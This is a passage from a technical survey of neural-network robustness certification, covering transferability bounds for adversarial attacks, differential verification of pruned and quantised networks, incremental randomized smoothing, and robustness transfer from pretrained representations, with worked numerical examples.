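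Zheng and colleagues therefore count only differences that matter for attacks, and call the result the adversarial model discrepancy. The simplest such measure is the largest difference between the two distributions' average risks at any input in the ball. The attacked input is in the ball, so this bounds the transferability gap by definition. It is the counterpart of the largest loss gap, with populations of models in place of f and g, and it can be just as loose. Suppose an attack fails on 10% of surrogates and 35% of targets, a gap of 0.25. If the two populations differ by 0.6 at some other input in the ball, the bound on the target risk is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, twice the true value.

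Computing this measure requires the target models, so an attacker without them can only choose surrogates varied enough to resemble likely targets. DRAP, the attack that Zheng and colleagues propose, does this and also searches for flat regions of the loss. It had higher success rates than 14 other attacks, and both parts of the method contributed. These results test the advice that follows from the bound, but they don't guarantee success against a new target whose weaknesses differ from those of the surrogates.

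### Does flatness make attacks transfer?

Many recent attacks look for inputs where the surrogate's loss is high throughout a neighbourhood instead of only at a narrow peak. The idea comes from training, where flat minima often seem to generalise better, although researchers dispute this. One possible explanation for the better generalisation is that the loss surface on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the one on the training data.

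Flatness would guarantee transfer if the target's loss were an exact copy of the surrogate's, shifted by an unknown distance of at most r. The target's loss at the attacked input would then be at least the surrogate's lowest loss within distance r of that input. Suppose one candidate input is at a peak where the surrogate's loss is 5 but drops to 0.1 within distance r, and another is on a plateau where the loss is 3 and stays at or above 2.5 within that distance. The target's loss is then guaranteed to be at least 0.1 at the first input and at least 2.5 at the second. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, or about 2.3, proves a mistake, so only the plateau input is guaranteed to fool the target.

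Without such a relation between the models, a flat surrogate loss guarantees nothing about the target's loss. The surrogate's loss can be high and constant across the entire ball while the target's loss is close to zero there.

Fan and colleagues reach the same conclusion less directly. They point out that attacks which seek flat regions control only some of the terms in their bound. For instance, a small gradient doesn't imply a small second derivative. In their example, sin(x²), the slope is zero at every peak, but the second derivative is about −6.3 at the peak where x² = π/2 and about −31 at the next one, where x² = 5π/2. However, the loss gap can be small even when its upper bound is large, so showing that flatness is insufficient requires an example such as the constant surrogate above.

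Zheng and colleagues defend flatness and present their theory as the foundation that flatness-seeking attacks lacked. But flatness is only one of several terms in that theory, so the two papers disagree less than their titles and abstracts suggest. In their framework, flatness helps an attack transfer from the surrogates used to other models from the same distribution, but it does not bring that distribution closer to the target.

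## From 2019: carrying a guarantee over to a modified network

Developers rarely deploy a network exactly as they first trained it. They may prune it (remove weights or whole neurons), quantise it (store its weights with fewer bits), or retrain it on new data. Each change produces a different function, so a certificate for the old network doesn't by itself cover the new one. Certifying the new network from scratch can take as long as it did the first time, and developers have to repeat the process for every compressed version they try.

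Since 2019, researchers have developed two ways to reuse a network's guarantee after the network is modified. Difference bounds prove how much the original and modified networks' scores can differ anywhere in the ball, but so far they work only for fairly small networks. Noise-based certificates measure how often the two networks disagree on randomly perturbed inputs. They work for large image classifiers, but they hold only with high probability and apply to a version of the network averaged over noise.

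### How much the scores may change

Suppose a verifier has shown that the old network f predicts class c on the whole ball with a margin of at least m. Suppose also that no score of the new network g differs from the corresponding score of f by more than β anywhere in the ball. At any input, the score of c then falls by at most β and a rival's score rises by at most β. So g also predicts c on the whole ball if

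m > 2β

The factor of 2 is necessary in general, because both changes can happen at the same input. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the condition in the opposite direction. The method verifies a pruned network, which takes up less of the special-purpose optimisation hardware, then transfers the certificate to the original network.

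This requires the developer to keep the value of m, not just a record that f passed its robustness test, since m could be tiny. Bounding the change in the margin directly, instead of the change in each score, can avoid the factor of 2.

The two-class example from the section on relaxations shows what a difference bound can save. There, the wrong class's score minus the right class's score was f(x) − 2.5, with

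f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and both inputs in [−1, 1]. Branch and bound proved that f never exceeds 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. Suppose retraining changes one weight from 1 to 1.1:

g(x) = ReLU(1.1x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The input to the first ReLU changes by 0.1x₁, which is at most 0.1 in size. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so g and f differ by at most 0.1. The margin is still at least 0.4, so the certificate carries over. Applying the triangle relaxation to g alone gives an upper bound of 3.1. This is above 2.5, so certifying g from scratch would take another round of branch and bound.

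If each score changes by at most β, cross-entropy changes by at most 2β. The largest loss gap is therefore at most 2β, and by the two-model inequality, so is the difference between the worst-case losses. The sharper formula from the section on Lipschitz constants also applies, with D = 2β. For example, if f has a worst-case loss of at most 0.3 and β is 0.2, this formula bounds the worst-case loss of g by 0.42, which is below ln 2 and so certifies the input for g.

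### Why separate bounds fail

Subtracting the output ranges of two networks can give a loose bound on their difference, because it ignores the fact that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x for x in [−1, 1]. Their ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], so subtracting them allows a difference of up to 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size.

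For two identical copies of 2x, the method gives a bound of 4, although the difference is always 0. The error depends on how much each output varies over the ball, so it can stay large however small the modification is.

Joining the two networks into one, with a shared input and the output g − f, only partly solves the problem. A verifier that keeps linear expressions in x can cancel 2.1x against 2x, but the cancellation stops at unstable ReLUs. Suppose two identical ReLUs both receive z, which lies in [−1, 1]. At z = 0, the triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.5, so one copy can take the value 0 and the other 0.5. Both actually return 0, and later layers can magnify this error.

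Paulsen and colleagues joined two identical copies of a network into one and tested whether two verifiers for single networks, ReluVal and DeepPoly, could prove that the copies agree. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours. DeepPoly cannot find the proof however long it runs, because it doesn't refine its first answer. Their own program, ReluDiff, proved in less than a second that the copies agree to within an arbitrarily small tolerance.

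### Propagating the difference

ReluDiff pairs each neuron in the old network with its counterpart in the new one and bounds the difference between them, layer by layer. Let n and n′ be the values of two paired neurons, and let w and w′ be the weights that connect them to the next layer. Adding and subtracting w′n gives

w′n′ − wn = w′(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)n

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that the modified weight creates. Summing these terms over all incoming connections and adding any change in the bias gives the difference before the next ReLU. The two networks share their input, so the difference starts at 0. If their weights are also the same, both terms are 0 in every layer, so ReluDiff handles identical networks immediately.

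In one of the paper's examples, x₁ lies in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]. Rounding the weights to whole numbers changes a neuron's input from 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂. The difference is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

The ReLU step has nine cases, because each of the two neurons can be always active, always inactive or unstable. If both are active, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are inactive, it becomes 0. If one is active and the other inactive, the difference is the active neuron's value, up to sign. When both are unstable, ReluDiff uses the fact that the ReLU preserves the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. A difference between 0.5 and 1.1 therefore becomes a difference between 0 and 1.1. For the whole example network, subtracting separate ranges gives [−25.76, 22.93], and ReluDiff gives [−0.53, 6.81].

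If the resulting bound is still too wide, ReluDiff splits the range of one input in half and repeats the analysis on each part. It picks the input for which the width of the range times the difference between the two networks' gradients is largest. An input with a strong effect on both outputs may have little effect on their difference, so splitting its range would do little to tighten the bound.

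The weak point is the unstable ReLU. Suppose the difference before it is 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with both inputs in [−2, 2]. ReluDiff replaces this expression with its extremes, −0.4 and 0.4, and later layers can no longer cancel it against anything. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep a linear expression instead. If the difference d before two unstable ReLUs ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the difference after them lies between

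−l(d − u)/(u − l) and u(d − l)/(u − l)

With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, these are d/2 − 0.2 and d/2 + 0.2. At any input, this range is half as wide as [−0.4, 0.4]. NeuroDiff also assigns new variables to the differences at some early unstable neurons. If such a difference reaches a later neuron along two paths with opposite signs, its error partly cancels. The table shows the effect on a small network with rounded weights.

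| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, subtracted | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff, linear expressions only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| NeuroDiff, with new variables | [−1.65, 1.18] |

New variables take extra computing time, and NeuroDiff limits their number. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) builds them into the representation. Its program, VeryDiff, uses zonotopes, in which each neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that each range from −1 to 1. An input in [4, 6], for example, becomes 5 + e. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, and all three share variables. The affine step is the same as in ReluDiff. For two unstable ReLUs with d in [−0.4, 0.4], VeryDiff represents the output difference as d/2 + 0.2e′, where e′ is a new variable.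 This covers the same range as NeuroDiff's two lines, and the error term can cancel in later layers.

### What the verifiers have proved

Paulsen and colleagues tested whether ReluDiff could prove that a score stays within a set tolerance on 49 networks whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 such properties, while ReluVal and DeepPoly each proved at most 413. ReluDiff did worse on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, proving only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff is up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

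These proofs are not enough to carry a certificate over, because both programs checked a single score, usually that of the predicted class, and the margin condition also requires bounds on the rivals' scores. VeryDiff checks every score. Teuber and colleagues used tolerances of 0.05 for the aircraft networks of ACAS Xu, whose scores range from about −0.5 to 0.5, and 1 for digit classifiers. If every score stays within these tolerances, the margin condition preserves a certificate when the old network's margin is above 0.1 for ACAS Xu or 2 for the digit classifiers. The table shows how many properties each program proved within two minutes per problem.

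| Networks | Problems | VeryDiff | VeryDiff without difference zonotopes | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5–30% of neurons pruned | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| MNIST digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| MNIST digits, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | – |

The comparison with α,β-CROWN somewhat favors VeryDiff, because Teuber and colleagues ran every program on a single processor core, whereas α,β-CROWN normally uses a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples to false properties of the pruned digit networks, 110 compared with VeryDiff's 62.

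The two VeryDiff columns are a fairer test of difference bounds, since they differ only in whether the difference zonotope is used. On digits, the zonotope raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352, and it still helped after retraining had changed the remaining weights. On ACAS Xu it added one proof. Those networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input ranges probably settles most problems without it. VeryDiff also found 153 counterexamples there, leaving three of the 306 problems open.

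The digit perturbations were small. Every pixel could change by 3 to 6 brightness levels, which is a maximum-norm radius of at most 0.024. Certified training on the same dataset often uses a radius of 0.3. In other problems, an attacker could change 15 to 24 pixels freely.

Quantisation raises a further problem because a real 16-bit network rounds the results of its calculations as well as its weights. Teuber and colleagues warn that there is no principled argument that any available equivalence verifier handles such rounding soundly, so they left out the 16-bit networks. ReluDiff rounds its own bounds outwards, but this doesn't cover the rounding in the deployed network. When the modification is itself rounding, the omitted error may be comparable in size to the difference under study.

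### Proving that two networks choose the same class

For a classifier, it may seem more natural to ask whether the two networks always choose the same class than whether their scores stay close. Teuber and colleagues call the first Top-1 equivalence. VeryDiff proved slightly fewer Top-1 equivalence properties with the difference zonotope than without it: 885 versus 895 on pruned digit networks, and 1,401 versus 1,433 on the retrained ones. Computing the difference took time that VeryDiff could otherwise have used to split the input region.

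Suppose the difference bound shows that the modification changes the margin by at most 0.3. Where the old network's margin is 0.1, the new one's lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so the new network might choose either class. Top-1 equivalence requires agreement at every input, including those where the old network is close to a tie. There, no difference bound that allows the margin to shrink can prove agreement, however accurate it is. Teuber and colleagues therefore regard this as a limit of differential verification in general, rather than of zonotopes.

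This doesn't contradict the margin condition, because a certificate with a margin of at least m rules out near-ties inside the ball. It does restrict where difference bounds are useful, because a quick method that can prove a large margin for the old network can often prove one for the new network directly. Difference bounds save the most work when the old certificate required a long search and the modification was small, as in the example with the weight of 1.1.

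Teuber and colleagues also prove that Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Finding an input where the networks choose different classes is therefore NP-complete, so comparing two networks is, in the worst case, as hard as verifying one. Earlier work had proved the same for score tolerances. That problem is hard because if one network always outputs 0, bounding the difference means bounding the other network alone.

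### Requiring agreement only where the old network is confident

To make difference bounds useful for whole regions, Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker property. The networks have to agree only where the old one gives some class a probability of at least δ. If class i has a probability of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so

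s_i − s_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)) for every other class j

With δ = 0.9, the old margin is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so a difference bound below 2.2 on how much the margin shrinks is enough to guarantee agreement. Conversely, if each score provably differs by at most 1 between the two networks, the margin changes by at most 2. This guarantees agreement wherever the old network's confidence is at least 0.88, since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2.

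With two classes, the condition on the scores is equivalent to the condition on the probability. With more classes, the score condition also admits some inputs with confidence below δ. For five classes and δ = 0.9, it can admit inputs with a confidence of only 0.69, when the other four classes share the remaining probability equally. The verifier has to prove agreement at more inputs than necessary, so the method is sound but may fail to prove some properties that hold.

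The tests used networks that sort particle jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, into five classes. These networks must be small because they are used to select which data to keep in real time. Teuber and colleagues pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained the networks. They then tested whether verifiers could prove that the pruned networks agreed with the originals on regions extending up to three standard deviations from the mean of each input, far beyond a small ball around one example. VeryDiff proved 77 properties, and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

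VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 problems, so most of the pruned networks disagreed with a confident original network somewhere in the region. VeryDiff proved 73 properties without difference bounds, so these bounds don't explain most of its lead over α,β-CROWN. They mainly saved time, with speedups of up to 677 times at δ = 0.99. In one case with δ = 0.9, VeryDiff finished the proof in 300 seconds. Without the difference zonotope, it had covered 19% of the region at the ten-minute limit.

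Some of the guarantees also cover very little. The highest threshold was a confidence of 0.9999999, which corresponds to a margin of about 16. For three of the ten networks where α,β-CROWN proved anything, neither program could prove a guarantee at a lower threshold.

Teuber and colleagues measured how the benefit depends on the modification on a second set of networks, which classify rice grains. The difference zonotope raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236 when they only pruned the networks, and from 339 to 347 when they also retrained them. The speedups shrank when the weights of the two networks differed more and when the number of hidden layers rose from two to four.

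The weaker property hasn't been shown to be easier in theory. Teuber and colleagues prove that it is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the coNP-complete problems. They don't prove it coNP-complete, because their argument for Top-1 equivalence doesn't cover the exponentials in the formula for confidence.

### Reusing parts of an old proof

A developer can also keep parts of the proof. A verifier that splits ReLUs into cases finds many combinations of cases that no input can produce, or that cannot lead to a violation. Often a few of the cases are enough to rule out a combination. A minimal set of such cases, called an unsat core, rules out every combination that contains it.

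*MUC-G4* (2025) uses the cores from the original network's proof to guide the search on the compressed network. Suppose the original proof showed that neurons 3 and 8 cannot both be active during a violation. If the same conflict exists in the compressed network, the verifier can skip every case in which both are active. The verifier must recheck the conflict because the weights have changed, but this is a much smaller problem than the full search. Unlike a difference bound, this approach needs no spare margin.

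In the experiments, a relatively high share of the cores remained valid after quantisation, which suggests that the ReLUs mostly kept their states. After pruning, the conflicts in the two networks were less similar and the search took longer. According to *MUC-G4*, the overall running time may be unsatisfactory, largely because the tests used a conventional linear-programming solver. A faster verifier could replace it.

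### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers altogether. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the class that f chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certificate that later work uses. If f chooses class c with probability at least p > 1/2 under the noise, the smoothed classifier returns c for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

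R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof asks how far the probability of c can fall when an attacker shifts the input by δ. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs. Among all classifiers that choose c with probability p before the shift, the worst one has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, with the other class on the side towards which the cloud moves. For this classifier, the probability of c after the shift is

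Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a shift of length 0.3 lowers the probability of c from 0.90 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where c may lose its majority. Every other classifier with the same p gives c at least as high a probability after the same shift.

The certificate is tight in the sense that the flat classifier attains the bound, so no larger radius is valid for all classifiers with the same p. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing changes no prediction, and the radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a particular deep network, the certificate can be very loose. Suppose f is wrong on a fine, regular pattern that covers 10% of every small region of the input space. Shifting the input then barely changes the probability of c, and the smoothed classifier returns c everywhere, but the certified radius is still 0.64.

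Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method runs f on many noisy copies of the input and calculates a lower confidence limit for p. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, this limit is at most 0.99993, even if f assigns every copy the same class, so the radius is at most about 3.8σ.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the method works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified about 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. LipNeXt certified fewer images at a radius of 1, but its guarantee is deterministic and takes a single run per image.

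### Subtracting the disagreement

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, carry this certificate over to a modified network. Let ζ be an upper limit on the probability that the old and new networks choose different classes when both receive the same noisy input. The old network chooses c with probability at least p, and in at most a share ζ of all cases the new network disagrees. The new network therefore chooses c with probability at least p − ζ, and its smoothed version has the radius

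σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

as long as p − ζ is above one half. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.90 and ζ = 0.02, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.59.

The two networks may differ arbitrarily on that 2% of noisy inputs. For example, a pruned network could have a very different score in a small part of the ball. This would make β large and cause the margin condition to fail, but it would hardly affect ζ if noisy inputs rarely fell there.

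The method saves computation because estimating a probability near 0 takes fewer samples than estimating one near 0.5. For an error of 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence, Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of 0.05 takes 41,500 samples, while estimating one of 0.5 takes 216,900. They also store the random seeds and the old network's outputs, so only the new network has to run. The chances of error add up, so if the estimates of p and ζ each fail with probability at most 0.001, the new certificate fails with probability at most 0.002.

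Disagreement was rare in their measurements. After quantisation to 8 bits, the average ζ was 0.009 for a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for a 50-layer ImageNet network. After pruning the smallest 10% of the weights, it was 0.010 and 0.008. These figures come from 1,000 samples per image. Even if none of those samples disagreed, the upper limit at 99% confidence would be 0.0046, so a good part of the measured values may reflect the sample size.

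A small ζ can still reduce the radius substantially when the old network is very consistent, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. With σ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02, a network with p = 0.99 loses 0.22 of its radius, from 1.16 to 0.94, while one with p = 0.90 loses only 0.05. Ugare and colleagues therefore estimate the new network's probability from scratch when p exceeds 0.99 on CIFAR-10 or 0.995 on ImageNet.

The largest speedup was on the CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, where reaching the same average certified radius on 500 images took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. The speedup on ImageNet was smaller, for example from 53.9 to 40.6 hours. After pruning 20% of the ImageNet network's weights, the method was slower than starting again at two of the three noise levels.

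The main source of slack is the formula's assumption that every disagreement takes a vote away from c, and more samples don't remove it. In some disagreements the new network chooses c where the old one didn't, and fresh sampling counts those votes. Ugare and colleagues found that their method gave larger radii only when the new network's sample was less than about 70% the size of the original one.

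### What the statistical guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the compressed network on its own. Even where the smoothed classifier is certified, the compressed network may misclassify the unperturbed image, or its prediction may change after a tiny perturbation. To get the guarantee, the developer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction and so offsets some of the computation that compression was meant to save.

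The old certificate must also come from smoothing, because a Lipschitz bound or a branch-and-bound proof doesn't supply p. ζ is specific to one input, so the stored results speed up certification on a fixed test set, but a new image requires samples from both networks.

*SimCert* (2026) also seeks probabilistic certificates, here for the similarity between a compressed network and its original. It notes that most quantisation methods leave the architecture unchanged, so existing differential verifiers can compare the two networks. Pruning that removes neurons breaks the pairing between their layers, but NeuroDiff and VeryDiff can restore it by treating a removed neuron as one whose weights are all 0.

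### Fine-tuning and language models

ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff were built for feed-forward ReLU networks. The attention layers of language models also multiply input-dependent quantities together. For a product ab that becomes a′b′ in the modified model, the same algebra gives

a′b′ − ab = a′(b′ − b) + (a′ − a)b

This has the form of the affine step, but with a′ in place of a fixed weight. A verifier would have to bound a′ and b over the whole ball, as well as the two differences, and a large a′ or b would magnify small changes. Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, can also change many weights at once, and VeryDiff's advantage shrank as the two networks' weights differed more.

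Subtracting ζ from p is valid for any architecture and any kind of random noise. Gaussian noise can't be applied directly to words, but Ugare and colleagues cite smoothing methods for discrete changes, which have their own formulas for the certified region. Those formulas could use p − ζ in place of p. The size of the remaining certified region would depend on how often the two models disagree, and developers usually fine-tune a model to change some of its answers.

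## From 2022: robustness passed on from a pretrained representation

The difference bounds in the last section compare two networks that score the same classes. But developers often reuse a network for a task with different classes, where there are no old scores to compare with the new ones. They remove the last layer of a network pretrained on a large dataset and train a new linear layer, the head, on the input's representation, which is the vector of numbers that the rest of the network computes. Training only the head is called linear probing.

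The head receives only the representation, so an attack can change the scores only by changing the representation. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to bound the loss increase for any new task. In the paper's experiments with classifiers, the bound was 12 to 55 times too large. The quantity the bound is based on still helps predict on which data a network will remain robust.

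### The bound and its proof

Let g(x) be the representation of x, and let W be the head's weight matrix, with one row W_j for each class. The score of class j is W_j · g(x). The furthest that an attack can move the representation is

M(x) = the maximum of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ over all x′ in the ball

The distance between representations is Euclidean, but the ball can use any norm. Nern and colleagues call the average of M(x) over a dataset the adversarial sensitivity score, or AS score. Computing it doesn't require labels or a head.

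Suppose the loss is C-Lipschitz in the maximum norm of the scores. For cross-entropy, C is 2. Then on any finite dataset,

average loss increase ≤ C · max_j ‖W_j‖ · AS score

For the proof, take an input x with label y, and let x′ be the input in the ball with the highest loss. Then

loss increase = ℓ(W g(x′), y) − ℓ(W g(x), y)

≤ C · max_j |W_j · (g(x′) − g(x))|

≤ C · max_j ‖W_j‖ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

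≤ C · max_j ‖W_j‖ · M(x)

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz property of the loss. The next is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the inner product of two vectors to the product of their lengths. The last holds because x′ is in the ball, so the representation moves by at most M(x). Averaging over the dataset gives the bound. If the loss is Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm instead, the spectral norm of W replaces the largest row length. If it is Lipschitz in the 1-norm, the sum of the row lengths replaces it.

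To cover new data, Nern and colleagues add a sampling term. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the expected loss increase is at most the bound computed on n random inputs plus

B · √(ln(2/ρ) / (2n))

where B is an upper limit on the loss. With 10,000 inputs and ρ = 0.01, this term is 0.016B. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a model chosen independently of the n inputs, so they can't be the ones used to train the head. For cross-entropy, B has to come from a limit on the scores.

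### How loose the bound is

Nern and colleagues started from two public networks, one adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. They trained new heads for CIFAR-10, for the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and for Intel Image, which contains photographs of six kinds of scene. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD, at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 network and 1/255 for the ImageNet network. The normalised loss increase in the table is the loss increase divided by 2 · max_j ‖W_j‖, so by the theorem it cannot exceed the AS score.

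| Pretrained on | New task | Loss increase | Bound on it | Normalised loss increase | AS score | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 19 | 0.09 | 2.11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.47 | 6.5 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 13 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.14 | 60 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 14 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 9.40 | 213 | 2.33 | 53.2 | 23 |
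| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.14 | 7.7 | 0.05 | 2.75 | 55 |

Every bound in the table is more than nine times ln 2, the threshold for a cross-entropy certificate, even though the ImageNet network's loss on Intel Image rose by only 0.14.

PGD searched for the highest loss and, in a separate run, for the largest movement of the representation. It may have missed both maxima, so neither side of the comparison is certified. The true ratios could be higher or lower, and multiplying the measured AS score by the weight norm doesn't give a sound bound on the loss increase.

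### Where the slack comes from

The representation may move in directions that the head ignores, the same mismatch that makes the product of layer norms too large. Suppose g(x) = (x₁, 10x₂), ε is 0.1 in the maximum norm, and the head has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The representation can move by √(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.005, almost entirely along its second coordinate, so the bound on the loss increase is 2.01. But the scores are x₁ and −x₁, which each change by at most 0.1, so the loss rises by at most 0.2.

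A regression experiment suggests that this source of slack is large. Nern and colleagues pretrained a small network to estimate the orientation of shapes in synthetic images, then trained heads that each estimate one number, such as the shape's size or horizontal position. Each head has a single row, and the loss is the distance between the estimate and the true value, so it changes at its full rate whenever the estimate moves away from the truth. Under maximum-norm attacks, the AS score was still about 7 to 115 times the normalised loss increase. The representation had 84 coordinates, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size averages about 0.09 in absolute value, which alone would make the bound about 11 times too large.

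For classifiers, using the largest row length for every class adds some slack. Cross-entropy never rises by more than the largest increase in s_j − s_y over the wrong classes j. This gives the sharper bound

loss increase ≤ max_j ‖W_j − W_y‖ · M(x)

Adding the same vector to every row of W doesn't change the predictions, the loss or the sharper bound, but it can make the bound of Nern and colleagues arbitrarily large. If the rows are orthogonal and equally long, however, the sharper bound is smaller than theirs by a factor of only 1.4, so row lengths probably explain little of the slack in the table.

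The loss also rarely changes at its maximum rate. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 network had an average clean loss of 0.82, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44 for the right class. At that probability, the loss rises 0.56 times as fast as the other classes' scores rise relative to the right class's score. The ImageNet network on Intel Image had an average clean loss of 0.25, which corresponds to a rate of 0.22. This lower rate may be one reason why this pair has the highest ratio in the table.

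The last line of the proof replaces how far the representation moves at the input where the loss is highest with the furthest it moves anywhere in the ball. The input that moves the representation furthest may barely raise the loss. Nern and colleagues did not measure how much each step contributes.

The bound grows with the weight norm, which is a reason to penalise large weights when training the head. With such a penalty, the largest row length of the CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 network fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the loss increase fell from 0.74 to 0.46. However, dividing all the weights by 10 also shrinks the bound without changing any prediction. A smaller loss increase therefore doesn't show by itself that the predictions have become more robust.

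### A test for single inputs

Nern and colleagues also derived a condition for individual predictions. If the model predicts class c at x, it predicts c on the whole ball if

M(x) < the minimum over j ≠ c of (s_c(x) − s_j(x)) / ‖W_c − W_j‖

The lead of c over j changes by (W_c − W_j) · (g(x′) − g(x)), whose absolute value is at most ‖W_c − W_j‖ · M(x), so the lead cannot fall to zero. The right-hand side is the distance from g(x) to the nearest decision boundary in representation space. This test uses neither the loss nor the row lengths, so it avoids the slack from both. It still treats every movement as if it pointed straight at the nearest boundary.

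| Pretrained on | New task | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

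PGD did not change the prediction for any image that passed the test. But many images that withstood PGD failed the test, including, with the CIFAR-100 network, at least 68% of them on CIFAR-10, 82% on Fashion-MNIST and 54% on Intel Image. Some of these images may have adversarial examples that PGD missed. The shares that pass are also somewhat uncertain, because a second set of results for the same network and radius gives 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1%.

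Nern and colleagues suggest that most images that pass the test would withstand attacks at twice the radius. In one set of CIFAR-10 results, 18.4% of images withstood such attacks, more than the 11.3% that passed the test. But these percentages don't show how much the two groups overlap.

Turning the test into a certificate requires a sound upper bound on M(x). If the representation is linear, g(x) = Ax, one can multiply the two layers together instead of bounding M(x). *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) does this for two classes. If the head's weights are u, the largest change in the score is exactly ε times the dual norm of Aᵀu. In the example with g(x) = (x₁, 10x₂) and u = (1, 0), the largest change is 0.1, while the bound ‖u‖M(x) is 1.005.

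For deep networks, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) averages the representation over random noise, which makes the averaged representation Lipschitz. If every representation has length at most 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the Lipschitz constant is at most √(2/π)/σ. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 moves the averaged representation by at most 0.16. As with other smoothing methods, estimating the average from samples leaves a small probability of error.

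*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) proves a limit on how far the output of specially built attention layers can move within the ball. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors called values. These layers are built so that, everywhere in the ball, one value's weight is at least a set multiple of all the other weights combined, which keeps the output close to that value. If the limit is small enough compared with the margin, the prediction cannot change.

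### What the AS score predicts

For a given pretrained network, the AS score roughly ranks new datasets by how much robustness will be lost. With the ImageNet network, the score was 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and the loss increase rose in the same order. The score on ImageNet itself was 1.27, so a developer could have anticipated the loss of robustness before collecting any labels for the new tasks. Nern and colleagues also blurred CIFAR-100 images to simulate a change in the data. With the strongest blur, the CIFAR-100 network's score rose from 0.84 to 1.20 and its accuracy under attack fell from 46.8% to 35.5%.

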